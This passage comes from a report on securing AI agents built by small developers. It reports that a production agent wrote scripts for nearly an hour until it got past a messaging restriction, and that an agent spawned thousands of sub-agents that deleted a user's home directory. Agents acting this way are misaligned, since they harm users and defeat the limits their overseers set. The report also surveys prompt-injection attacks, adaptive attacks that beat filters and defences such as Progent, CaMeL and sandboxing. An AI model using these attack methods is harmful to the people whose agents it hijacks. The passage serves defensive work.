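The study setting may have made people less careful than usual. One participant was satisfied with the result for a study but said he would not have accepted it at work. But several described workplaces where pressure to deliver discouraged careful review. Bappy and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the design of the tools, which encourage people to ask for working code first and think about security afterwards. That fits the sessions, but the study had no comparison group using a different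 tool, so it can't separate the tool's influence from ordinary haste.

The refund seller could easily make the same omission. If the seller asks for "a function that refunds an order", the resulting code may work but never check the delivery date. The seller may understand prompt injection well and still not connect it with that request.

### Incentives and costs for builders

People who build agents also accept risks they understand. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 builders at 12 organisations between February and May 2026. Some said teams were reluctant to add safeguards that might make an agent less capable. One, who works on a commercial coding agent, said, "Everyone knows it is dangerous, but for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed".

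The builders described serious failures. In one, a production agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way past a restriction on broadcasting messages. In another, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. The builders preferred to enforce important limits outside the prompt, for example by intercepting tool calls, restricting access and requiring a person's approval. In the follow-up survey of 80 builders, 81% rated this practice effective. The ratings are opinions rather than measurements, but the advice is consistent with the case for checking refunds in ordinary code.

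Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, and Lyu and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to smaller firms. A solo seller has no manager demanding a faster release but may need the next sale to pay the rent. Unless a contract makes the seller cover the losses, the seller may also have less incentive to prevent wrongful refunds, because the shop loses money before the seller does.

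The only direct evidence on cost comes from the interviews, and it concerns testing in general. One builder said that running a full evaluation after every code change would be prohibitively expensive because each run uses a paid model. Others said that realistic test environments took a long time to build. Builders also found that an agent's behaviour could change when the provider updated the model, even if they had changed nothing.

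For the refund seller, this means an agent that ignored a fake management notice in March might obey it in June. The seller would have to pay for the test again to find out. A date check in ordinary code doesn't depend on the model, so the seller needs to retest it only when the code changes.

### What agent developers ask about

Asgari and colleagues studied 3,191 questions about agents on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 64,098 problem reports from 18 popular agent projects on GitHub. Software sorted the posts into topics by the words they contained, and the researchers then read a sample from each topic and named it. None of the seven Stack Overflow topics or thirteen GitHub topics has security in its name. The largest Stack Overflow topic, with 22% of the questions, was installation and conflicts between software packages.

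The closest match is a GitHub topic called "Policy & Template Enforcement Friction", which includes guardrails, validation rules and compliance problems. It accounts for about 9% of the reports and was among the hardest topics to resolve. But the topic also covers prompt templates and the required format of a model's output, so the figure does not measure how many developers struggle with security controls.

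Agent developers may care about security more than these results suggest. The method can scatter a less common subject across several topics, so a question about limiting a tool's access might be counted under workflow control. Many projects also ask people to report vulnerabilities privately, so those reports don't appear in the public list. And developers can't ask about a danger they haven't noticed. The posts do show what takes up developers' attention, and those struggling to get an agent to run may have little attention left for its permissions.

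None of the four studies that questioned developers reports which security standards they know or follow. A small developer who doesn't follow the ETSI baseline may never have heard of it, may have given up because it was too long, or may have decided that no customer would ask about it. A plain-language version would help only those who gave up. ACT's claim that uncertainty holds small developers back is plausible, but these studies don't test it.

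### Why more warnings may not help

A longer list of warnings is unlikely to change much for developers who already know the risks. Nearly three-quarters of the people Wu and colleagues surveyed knew of a problem, and adding an eleventh risk to OWASP's list of ten would not give them more time to check an agent's requests. Warnings could help beginners more, because someone who has never heard of prompt injection has no reason to keep an agent with access to a payment key from reading strangers' email. Surveys of active users probably include few such people.

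The timing and content of a warning also matter. Bappy and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure AI-generated code. Participants saw that advice while they were deciding what to do with the code. Developers who read a general warning weeks earlier have to remember it when it applies, and the coding sessions suggest that they often don't. People also stop noticing warnings that are repeated.

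Guidance is more promising when it is specific and tied to a step in the work. For example, "Before you accept code that moves money, ask what stops a second refund on the same order" is easier to act on than a paragraph about excessive agency. The engineer who asked the assistant about remaining concerns used a similar step. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, people who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review. These people may be more careful in general, so the link doesn't prove that the habit would help everyone.

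Developers asked for limits and records more than for advice. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% wanted lasting information or audit logs, and 56% wanted finer control over permissions. One respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools so they wouldn't have to pay attention all the time. A small developer can set some of these limits once, and secure defaults could make that step unnecessary.

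## Experiments on defences a small team could adopt

Researchers have tested several of the limits that developers ask for, and filters meant to catch an attack before the agent acts on it. Many of these tests use AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a trip, and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent reads. Researchers measure how often the agent carries out the planted instruction, called the attack success rate, and how often it still finishes the ordinary task. They need both measures because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but finish no tasks.

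None of the experiments compares small developers with large ones. The researchers installed the defences themselves, so the results are better evidence of how a defence works when experts set it up than of whether a person working alone could do so.

### Filters and hardened prompts

Hardening a prompt takes almost no effort. The developer adds delimiters that mark which text to trust (spotlighting) or repeats the user's request after the outside text (sandwiching). A filter is a separate model, usually a small one, that labels text as safe or unsafe before or after the main model handles it. Filters are also fairly easy to add because the agent itself doesn't change.

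Spotlighting and sandwiching do well against a fixed list of attacks but poorly against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success as low as 1% when AgentDojo's standard attacks were run against the two defences. The researchers then adapted the attacks to each defence, using software that kept revising the planted text and a contest with more than 500 people, and attack success rose above 95% for both. They tested 12 defences in all, and attack success exceeded 90% for most of them, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported rates near zero. Attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

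These attackers had large computing budgets, and their software had access to each filter's confidence score. A customer who wants $180 back will rarely make that much effort. But an attacker can practise on a private copy of an openly available filter, and wording that gets past it may work in every shop that uses it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, though filters also flag some honest text by mistake. That is a good reason for the refund seller to switch one on, but not to rely on it alone to protect the payment key.

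Filters are weakest against plausible claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that were identical except for one clause. One version claimed that the company had already authorised the email assistant to reply, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two filters from Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Neither could have done well, because they were given only the email and not what the user had authorised.

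A developer can also choose a model trained to resist injection, such as Meta's SecAlign. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, but adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues raised this to 96%. Attackers can also succeed more often without adapting if they ask for something close to the user's own task, such as a meeting announcement with the wrong starting time. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when attackers had three tries per task, SecAlign's failure rate rose from 3.2% on unrelated instructions to 36.7% on wrong answers of this kind.

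The training may even have side effects. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked only for a summary, SecAlign sent an unwanted reply to 88% of the emails that claimed authorisation, compared with 54% for the ordinary model it came from. They suggest that the training taught it to recognise the form of known attacks rather than to respect what the user had allowed. A small developer can't retrain a rented model, so it should treat the model's resistance as a way to reduce incidents.

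### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Developers can instead assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and design the agent so that this does little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. The paper recommends narrower agents because general-purpose ones are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees while they depend on current models.

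The refund seller could apply the principle as follows:

1. A model with no tools reads the email and fills in a form that has room only for an order number and one of six reasons.
2. Ordinary code rejects anything that doesn't fit the form and checks that the order belongs to the sender.
3. The code looks up the price and delivery date in the shop's records and applies the returns policy.
4. The code pays, refuses or passes the case to the shop's owner.

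The form has no field for the false notice from management, so the notice never reaches the step that decides on payment. Customers can still lie about the reason, for instance by claiming the grinder arrived broken, but they could tell a human clerk the same lie. The drawback is that an honest request that fits none of the six reasons has to wait for the owner.

This design needs only one short model call per decision, so it probably costs less to run than the original agent. A programmer who knows the shop's rules could build it without much security training. However, the case for its protection is an argument about its structure, not a measured attack rate. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compared defences outside the model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. For a related design, in which one model reads untrusted text and another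 can use the tools, they found only a description and no cost figures. The structural argument is convincing for a form as narrow as this one, but it is weaker if the developer adds a free-text field that another model reads before deciding.

### Rules on every tool call

Some agents have tasks too varied for a form. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts the check between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and the values the agent may give it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. For example, if a user asks the agent to post a summary of recent emails to their own Slack account, the rules allow a message to that account, but Progent blocks an attempt to forward the inbox to a stranger.

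Writing rules by hand for every possible request would take too long, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. Because an attacker might fool that model too, Progent uses a logic solver to compare the old rules with the new ones. A change that only removes permissions takes effect at once, while a change that adds one needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval, which should reduce the fatigue that leads people to approve requests blindly.

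With GPT-4o as the model, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second test set, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved every new permission. The rules that the model wrote before the agent read any outside text alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

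In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on part of AgentDojo with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack meant to mislead the model that writes the rules, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The filters did far worse, but the comparison is unfair because the filters faced extensive automated searches and hundreds of people, while Progent faced a single hand-written attack. That attack's new wording may also have been less persuasive to the agent itself. The researchers work for a company that builds similar defences, and nobody has peer-reviewed the study.

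In this test, Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the office tasks, where no attack had worked even without Progent, the completion rate fell from 56.3% to 28.5%. The small model also wrote the rules, which may explain why the drop was so much larger than with GPT-4o. A developer who rents a cheap model could find that Progent makes the agent safer but too unreliable to sell.

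The refund seller could avoid most of this cost by using fixed rules, because the refund agent does the same job all day. Progent accepts rules that a person writes once, and these need no extra model calls. One such rule could block any refund above $200. But these rules only compare a call's values with constants, so they cannot look up a delivery date or count the refunds already made that day. Those checks belong in the refund tool's own code. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hand-written rules are also easy to get wrong. Progent also does not control what the agent writes to a customer.

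CaMeL, another system outside the model, tracks where each piece of data came from. A model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside text. An interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its source and checks the labels before each tool call. The agent could not, for example, send a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported no successful injections of the kind it aims to stop. The agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without the defence, and used nearly three times as much model text.

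CaMeL is a poor choice for most small developers because they would have to rewrite the agent around it. Strong guarantees about data flow are also difficult because its interpreter runs a restricted form of Python and inherits some of the language's features, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains. A deeper problem for the refund agent is that the customer's email has to trigger the payment. The usual answer for such tasks is to have a person approve the action.

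Defences that separate instructions from data can also miss forged data. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that defences that stopped at least 99.3% of planted instructions let through up to 50% of attacks that imitated trusted details, such as a sender's name. The refund code should therefore take the sender's address directly from the mail service, not from the model's reading of the message.

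### From a server's code to an enforced rule

A developer who installs somebody else's MCP server usually gives it the same access to the computer as the agent has. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, limit that access with a system modelled on the permissions of Android phones. It turns a server's code into an enforced rule in five steps:

1. A language model reads the server's code and documentation. It lists the permissions the server needs from a fixed vocabulary, such as reading files or opening outgoing connections, with a reason for each. A stronger model merges five of these drafts into one list, called a manifest.
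2. The server's maintainer corrects the manifest and publishes it with the code.
3. When somebody runs the server, AgentBound asks that person to make each permission specific, for example by choosing one folder or one web address. The person cannot add a permission that the manifest lacks.
4. AgentBound starts the server in a container that holds only the chosen folder and settings. The container's firewall allows the chosen address and blocks all others.
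5. The container enforces these limits for as long as the server runs. A hijacked model can still ask the server to send a file elsewhere, but the connection fails.

In one test, a maps server contained altered code that sent requests to an attacker's address instead of Google's. The firewall allowed only Google's address, so the requests never left the container.

The automatic manifests were good but not reliable enough to use without review. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the maintainers of 96 popular servers. Most never replied, but of the 21 verdicts the researchers received, 17 (80.9%) judged the manifest correct. The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers and found that the automatic version matched exactly for 28 and had at least one error for the other 20. Most of the errors left out a permission the server needed, so they would break a feature rather than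 create a vulnerability.

Generating manifests for 296 servers with each of two vocabularies cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest. Writing one by hand took the researchers about 20 minutes. A solo developer can do either, though one of the two people who wrote manifests by hand had more than 15 years of industry experience.

### What the container stopped and missed

In the same experiments, Bühler and colleagues tested sandboxes against a server they built to try to steal a private login key. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. With network access blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With file access restricted as well, it could not read the key.

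They also tested 14 servers with known attacks or weaknesses from two public collections. The container blocked eight of the attacks, missed five and stopped only some forms of the last one. The attacks it missed stayed within the server's permissions. One got the agent to redirect a cryptocurrency payment through a service it was allowed to use, and another exploited an SQL injection flaw in a server that needed its database.

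A sandbox around the refund agent would have the same weakness, because the agent needs access to both the payment service and the mail host. Sandboxes are far more useful for coding agents and for servers written by strangers, where the main danger is access that the task doesn't need.

The container added little delay, up to about 0.4 seconds when a server started and less than a millisecond to a typical operation afterwards. The developer has to install Docker, a common program for running containers, but doesn't have to change the server. A fault in Docker could let an attacker escape the container. The researchers did not measure whether agents completed fewer tasks, which is a significant gap because a missing permission could block a legitimate task.

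### Free scanners for MCP servers

Free scanners have done poorly in tests, although a scanner seems easier to use than a container because one command returns a list of warnings. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 types of attack. One popular scanner, mcp-scan, detected four of the 120.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) includes a test of Cisco's scanner in its offline mode, which relies on fixed patterns. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the cases with tampered servers and 16.3% of the clean ones, so its warnings were not informative. At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 servers were malicious, the scanner would issue about 163 warnings, of which roughly two would be correct, and miss the other eight malicious servers. The researchers were promoting their own detector, and the attacks included reworded instructions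 and changes to a server's code, which the scanner could not see because it examines only the list of tools that a server presents.

Adding a language model to the scanner does not necessarily help. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) traces many of Cisco's false alarms to a model that relied on tools' descriptions and flagged powerful but legitimate tools as unsafe. The VIPER-MCP tool follows outside input through the code and tries to trigger the suspected fault in a running copy. It raised no false alarms on a set of servers with no known faults of this kind, but it cannot yet find several common faults, including SQL injection.

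Scanners are more dependable on narrow, mechanical questions. For *Same Name, Different Server*, one person checked a scanner's warnings by hand and found that 39 of the 42 about unpinned dependencies were correct. An unpinned dependency is an outside component without a fixed version number, so it can change the next time somebody installs the server. A maintainer can fix this in minutes.

Anyone who runs several scanners has to decide what to do when they disagree. *After the Party* (2026) compares three scanners on 61,990 skills, the add-ons for the OpenClaw agent. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them (39%), but all three flagged only 446. A marketplace run by volunteers would reject two-fifths of its skills if it acted on every warning, and fewer than 1% if it acted only when all three agreed. Neither policy is safe unless somebody reads the disputed code. A small developer would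 do better to scan for mechanical faults and run any unfamiliar server in a container, whatever the scan result.

### Protection, cost and skill compared

The studies used different models, attacks and tasks, so the figures below are not a ranking.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Running cost | Work to install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened prompts (Nasr and colleagues) | As low as 1% with fixed attacks, above 95% with adaptive ones | Not compared | A little extra text | Edit the prompt |
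| Filters (Nasr and colleagues) | 71% to more than 90% with adaptive attacks | Not compared | An extra model, usually small | Connect the filter |
| Form between the email and the decision | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured, probably low | Redesign the agent |
| Progent with GPT-4o (Shi and colleagues) | 39.9% without, 1.0% with | About the same | Extra model calls to write rules | Add a library or proxy, then set rules |
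| Progent with Qwen2.5-7B (Narisetty and colleagues) | 25.8% without, 4.2% with, 2.6% with an adaptive attack | 45.2% without, 27.1% with | About 15 times as many model calls | The same |
| CaMeL (figures from Narisetty and colleagues) | None within its stated aims | 84% without, 77% with | Nearly three times as much model text | Rewrite the agent |
| AgentBound's container (Bühler and colleagues) | Stopped 8 of 14 attacks, and a ninth in part | Not measured | Up to about 0.4 seconds at start | Install Docker and check a manifest |

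No defence in the table is cheap, easy to install and effective against every kind of attack. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers on agents and security and reached a similar conclusion. It found that stronger protection consistently took more time and model use.

A lack of expertise may hinder small teams more than a lack of money. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that formal rule languages demand more expertise than ordinary developers have. Generating rules automatically helps only partly. AgentSpec, one system they cite, missed nearly 30% of the rules it should have produced. Many products instead let users write rules in plain language, but these rules work only if the model follows them, so a prompt injection can override them.

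Wang and colleagues also examined 21 agent systems already in use. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 15 could ask for approval while running. None offered users the labels for trusted and untrusted data that CaMeL depends on. So a small developer can often find folder limits and approval prompts ready-made, but would have to build data tracking almost from scratch.

### What the impossibility argument leaves possible

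Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think better models won't fully fix the poor results for filters, because no fixed rule can stop every false claim without also rejecting some true ones. A false claim might be about who approved a refund, or it might appeal to the user's interests, for instance by warning that an important client will leave unless the agent confirms a meeting at once.

Their experiments support the practical part of this claim. A fixed set of attacks fooled an email assistant less than 1% of the time, but attacks that manipulated the circumstances succeeded 96.7% of the time. When a single message contained several requests, agents treated permission for one as permission for another in up to 65% of cases.

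The argument is narrower than the title *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* suggests. It doesn't apply where the agent can check the claim, for example against the owner's list of approvals. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call for better ways to verify such claims, and they accept that separating instructions from data makes sense for simple uses.

The argument also does not establish that strict rules block many honest requests. If a shop receives three late refund requests a month that deserve approval, sending them all to the owner takes a few minutes. Strict rules would hamper an assistant that negotiates contracts by email much more, because unusual requests from outsiders are a large part of its work. Small developers can therefore gain a good deal of security by choosing narrow products.

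### Repeated attempts and a hard limit

Attackers can also try again, so even a 1% failure rate offers little protection to an agent that anyone can email for free. Suppose the refund agent gives in to one malicious email in 100 and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 50% after 69 emails and about 99% after 500 (1 − 0.99^500).

Real attempts are not fully independent. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Some situations were probably much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on those added little. Assuming independence exaggerates the risk in such cases, but it can understate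 the risk when an attacker learns from each failure.

The seller can reduce the number of attempts with ordinary code. If the agent considers each order once and sends any further request about it to the shop's owner, an attacker with one purchase gets one automatic attempt instead of 500.

A hard limit on refunds caps the shop's losses even if every attack succeeds. Suppose an attacker finds wording that always works and uses it to claim $180 on each of 500 recent orders in one day. The shop would lose $90,000 without a limit, but only $900 with a limit of five refunds a day. The seller can calculate this without estimating the model's failure rate.

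The limit has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it, either in code outside the model or, better, at the payment service, because a thief who steals the refund key could bypass a limit that exists only in the seller's code. Even with a daily limit, losses could reach $27,000 after 30 days if nobody notices, so the code should alert the owner when the agent reaches the limit and stop automatic refunds until somebody has looked at them. This pause will sometimes make honest customers wait.

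Private data needs a different limit, because a single leaked file can do all the damage. The seller can check that the order an email concerns belongs to the sender, then give the agent access to only that order. A successful attack would expose one order instead of the shop's whole customer list.

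## Guidance and checklists for people without security staff

A daily refund limit takes little skill to build, but the refund seller first has to know that it protects the shops better than a more careful prompt. The seller could learn this from short guidance instead of a catalogue of a thousand controls. To be useful, the guidance has to be readable, show what to do first, and let the reader check that a step is complete.

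### NIST's guide for firms without employees

On 2 November 2026, NIST published a guide for businesses whose owners are their only paid workers. According to NIST's announcement, *Just Published* (2026), the United States has 34.8 million small businesses, and 81.9% of them are in this group. That is about 28.5 million firms, but they include lawyers, craft workers and delivery drivers, and the figure doesn't show how many build agents. It also leaves out unpaid maintainers and start-ups with employees.

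NIST's small-business guides from 2009 and 2016 addressed small firms in general. For the April draft of the new guide, *Small Business Cybersecurity*, Eliot, Marron and Thorn (2026) narrowed the audience after public comments and limited the guide to firms with simple IT. Eliot said that it assumes "no familiarity with cybersecurity", according to Help Net Security's *NIST publishes cybersecurity guide for businesses too small to have IT staff*.

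The guide follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The refund seller could apply them like this:

- Govern: list the security promises in the contracts with the forty shops, and the laws that apply.
- Identify: list every account, device, program and payment key the business depends on.
- Protect: secure logins, install updates and make backups.
- Detect: turn on alerts for new sign-ins and payments.
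- Respond: keep a paper list of people to call, and save the logs before changing anything.
- Recover: check that backups are safe before restoring from them.

For each action, NIST gives the reason, a first step and options for a growing business. According to anoni.net's *CSWP 50, NIST's cybersecurity guide for one-person businesses* (2026), NIST also highlights nine actions at the start. The first is to turn on multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, beginning with important accounts such as email and banking. One example is a passkey, which a person unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. It works only on the site where its owner registered it, so a fake site can't easily capture it.

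Some of this advice would have helped in the incidents described earlier. NIST suggests keeping at least one backup disconnected from the device, and a separate backup was the most important thing PocketOS lacked. A secure login matters more to the refund seller than to most sole traders, because an intruder who took over the seller's hosting account could reach the payment keys of forty shops.

Eliot said that owners can carry out many of the guide's actions with limited technical knowledge or little money. That is plausible for passkeys and updates, but according to anoni.net, the guide has no cost estimates for individual actions.

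### What the guide lacks for agent builders

NIST's advice on AI is for people who use AI products. It recommends that business owners list the AI tools they use, including features inside other software, and check how each one stores data, who can see that data and whether the provider trains on it. It also recommends reviewing what an AI tool writes before relying on it. ITmedia's *NIST推奨“強いパスワードの条件“とは*, a Japanese summary, adds that owners should find out how their business partners' AI systems access their data.

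The last point could prompt a shop's owner to ask the refund seller useful questions, but it wouldn't help the seller answer them. The published summaries mention no advice on limiting an agent's tools, handling text from strangers or capping payments. NIST's three example businesses belong to a lawyer, an artisan and a consultant, so none shows how to build software for customers.

The April draft comes closest in its entry on least privilege, which covers owners, employees and outside parties. It suggests using an ordinary account for daily work and giving people access to cloud services only for specific tasks. An agent needs the same restriction, but a beginner might not realize that a program can have too much access.

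The draft's advice on suppliers assumes the developer has some bargaining power. Eliot and colleagues suggest that contracts set out who is responsible for security. A solo seller normally has to accept a model provider's standard terms, and someone who downloads a free add-on may have no contract at all. A contract would offer little protection against the people who uploaded malicious OpenClaw skills, but a container can limit what an add-on can reach.

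NIST describes the actions in its guide as a starting point, not a checklist or a test of compliance, which is sensible for a guide covering millions of different businesses. The refund seller should use it to secure the business and look for other guidance on securing the product.

### Short guidance for people who build agents

OWASP's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* covers the product in 39 short practices across eight areas, including tools, memory, human approval and monitoring. A programmer can read it in one sitting, and code samples illustrate some of the advice. One sample replaces a tool that can run any command with one that can only read files in a reports folder.

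The sheet lists its practices without ranking them. It lists delimiters and filters for known attack phrases alongside limits on tools, although attackers who adapted their wording got past delimiters and filters in most attempts. It does rank an agent's actions by risk, from low for a document search to critical for a transfer of funds. A seller could use that ranking to decide which tool to restrict first.

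Copying the sample code can be dangerous. In one mirrored copy of the OWASP sheet, an approval function is meant to let only low-risk actions run without human approval. But it compares the risk labels as text, which Python orders alphabetically. "Critical" and "high" come before "low", so the function approves those actions automatically and requires human approval only for medium-risk ones. It also treats unfamiliar tools as high risk, so a new refund tool would issue refunds without anyone's approval. OWASP may since have corrected the official version, but a developer who had copied this one would discover the fault by requesting a single test refund.

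In *AI_Agent_Security_Cheat_Sheet*, GitHub contributor lidiiafedynchuk asked OWASP to add stronger controls for high-impact actions. The proposals included separating the decision to act from the action itself and adding replay protection, which stops anyone from using the same approved request twice. In the refund agent, a payment request could carry a unique number that works only once.

The seller also uses a coding agent, which has different risks. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* notes that many developers let these agents act without asking, which gives the agent all of the developer's permissions. The PocketOS agent used a token with far broader permissions than its task required, so this second sheet is relevant even to a developer whose product never runs code.

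The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's *security best practices* gives more exact advice but is much harder to read. It runs to about 5,000 words and is meant to be read alongside OAuth's security advice and the protocol's own authorization rules. It separates requirements from recommendations. For example, a server must reject any access token that another service's login system issued for a different server.

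Many of these rules are easy to test once a developer understands them. Some MCP servers give each user's unfinished work a number, called a state handle. Under the rules, a server must not treat that number as proof of identity. To test this, a developer can create two accounts, log in to the first and send the second account's number. The server passes if it refuses the request. The refund seller could run the same test with two shops, even if the agent doesn't use MCP.

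Some of the advice also helps people who aren't specialists. It warns developers not to write their own filter for internal network addresses, because attackers can disguise an address in ways that homemade filters miss. It recommends that a server on a user's own computer communicate with the agent's program through a direct channel instead of an open network port. As of the protocol version of 28 July 2026, the project has also deprecated automatic registration, the feature behind the most common flaw in the study of 119 OAuth servers. Older servers that still support it remain exposed.

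Model providers publish guides too. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a page in its developer documentation from October 2025, tells builders to keep untrusted text out of the developer's instructions, pass data between steps in fixed formats and leave tool approvals on. The refund form with room for only an order number and a reason is an example of a fixed format. The page also recommends OpenAI's newer models for their resistance to injection, which may be sound advice, though OpenAI profits from it.

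| Guidance | Length | Knowledge it requires | Can a reader check each item? | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's guide for firms without employees | More than 40 pages in the April draft, including worksheets | None | Often, such as whether a login needs a second step | Nine actions at the start |
| OWASP's agent cheat sheet | 39 short practices, with code | Programming | Sometimes; "treat all external data as untrusted" has no clear test | None among the practices |
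| MCP project's security advice | About 5,000 words | OAuth and web security | Usually | "Must" and "should" |
| OpenAI's page for agent builders | One web page | Basic experience of building agents | Sometimes | None |

"Must" and "should" indicate how binding a rule is, not how urgent it is. For example, a developer whose server has no login needs to add one before adjusting the exact settings of a consent page.

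Government texts on agents published in 2026 don't fill the gap. The six-agency guidance and the October incident practices are both written for organisations with staff, and NIST's planned overlays may require even more. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation has already implemented the SP 800-53 moderate baseline of 287 controls and extensions. If the single-agent overlay makes the same assumption, the refund seller would have to implement that baseline before starting on the controls for agents.

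### ACT's five assessment questions

ACT, the trade association for smaller software companies, proposed a much shorter assessment in its March 2026 filing. It named five factors that matter most when somebody decides whether to deploy an agent. The refund seller could answer them in a few lines:

1. What external actions can the agent take? It can refund past payments and send email.
2. How bounded is its environment? It can reach only four outside services, but anyone can send it mail.
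3. Which privileges, tools and sensitive data can it use? It has a refund key and can read the order a customer is asking about.
4. Who oversees actions with higher consequences? The shop's owner decides on late refunds and anything above $200.
5. What documentation supports safe deployment and incident response? One page lists the limits, the off-switch and the seller's phone number.

A shop owner can understand these answers without knowing what prompt injection is. ACT argues that a profile like this is more useful to small customers than long technical disclosures, which seems right for a first conversation.

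But the answers are only claims, and two sellers could give the same fourth answer even if one enforces the $200 limit in code and the other only mentions it in the prompt. The questions are also written for a single installation, so they may not reveal the danger of one server holding forty shops' keys. Two more questions would fix much of this: what stops the agent from exceeding each limit, and how many customers could a single break-in affect?

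ACT asked for a baseline, with added modules for riskier uses, but wrote neither. A plausible baseline would cover secure logins, secrets, updates, backups, logs and an off-switch. A module for agents that move money would add spending limits, and one for agents that run code would add a sandbox. A developer whose agent does both would use both modules, while the refund seller could skip the one for running code.

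Other filers asked for more technical content. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists their most frequent requests, including an agent overlay, narrow credentials, monitoring that can undo actions, and a layer of fixed rules outside the model. ACT's filing covers oversight and documentation but doesn't mention fixed rules in code, the one safeguard that would reliably have stopped the grinder refund. A module for agents that move money should therefore begin with fixed rules.

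### Evidence from ordinary software security

The best-known short baseline for organisations is Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014. It covers firewalls, secure settings, updates, access control and malware protection. An organisation answers a questionnaire and an outside body reviews the answers. This assessment costs the smallest firms a few hundred pounds. A more expensive version, Cyber Essentials Plus, includes hands-on testing.

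In *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019), Such, Ciholas and colleagues assessed whether the scheme's controls would protect small and medium-sized firms from attacks on 200 vulnerabilities that could be exploited over the internet with ready-made tools. The controls stopped or weakened nearly all of the attacks. This is good evidence that a short list of controls can handle common attacks if a firm follows it. The study doesn't show how many certified firms follow the list, or how well it works against an attacker who has time to adapt.

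The UK government also cites insurance data in which organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls made 92% fewer claims. The controls probably account for part of that difference, but owners who seek a certificate may already be more careful than others, which would lead to fewer claims even without the scheme. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar firms, ideally after giving a randomly chosen group help to join.

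For open-source projects, the nearest equivalent is Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It automatically checks a project for practices such as code review and pinned dependencies, then gives a score out of ten. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these scores predicted reported vulnerabilities in packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code.

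Packages with higher total scores had more reported vulnerabilities. Good practices probably didn't cause these vulnerabilities. Popular projects tend to have more contributors and better procedures, but they also attract more people looking for flaws. The scores explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in vulnerability counts.

A later study, *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (2025), was more favourable, finding that npm projects with higher scores had fewer open vulnerabilities and updated outside components faster. The two studies measured different things. A project can receive many vulnerability reports and still have few open vulnerabilities if its maintainers fix them quickly. Together, the studies make it plausible that the practices help, but they do not show how much a small project would gain by adopting them.

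Scorecard also puts maintainers who work alone at a disadvantage. They have nobody to review their code, and code review was among the practices most closely linked to vulnerability counts in the 2023 study. The score therefore reflects the number of people on a project as well as the care they take. A large customer that required a minimum score would exclude some careful volunteers.

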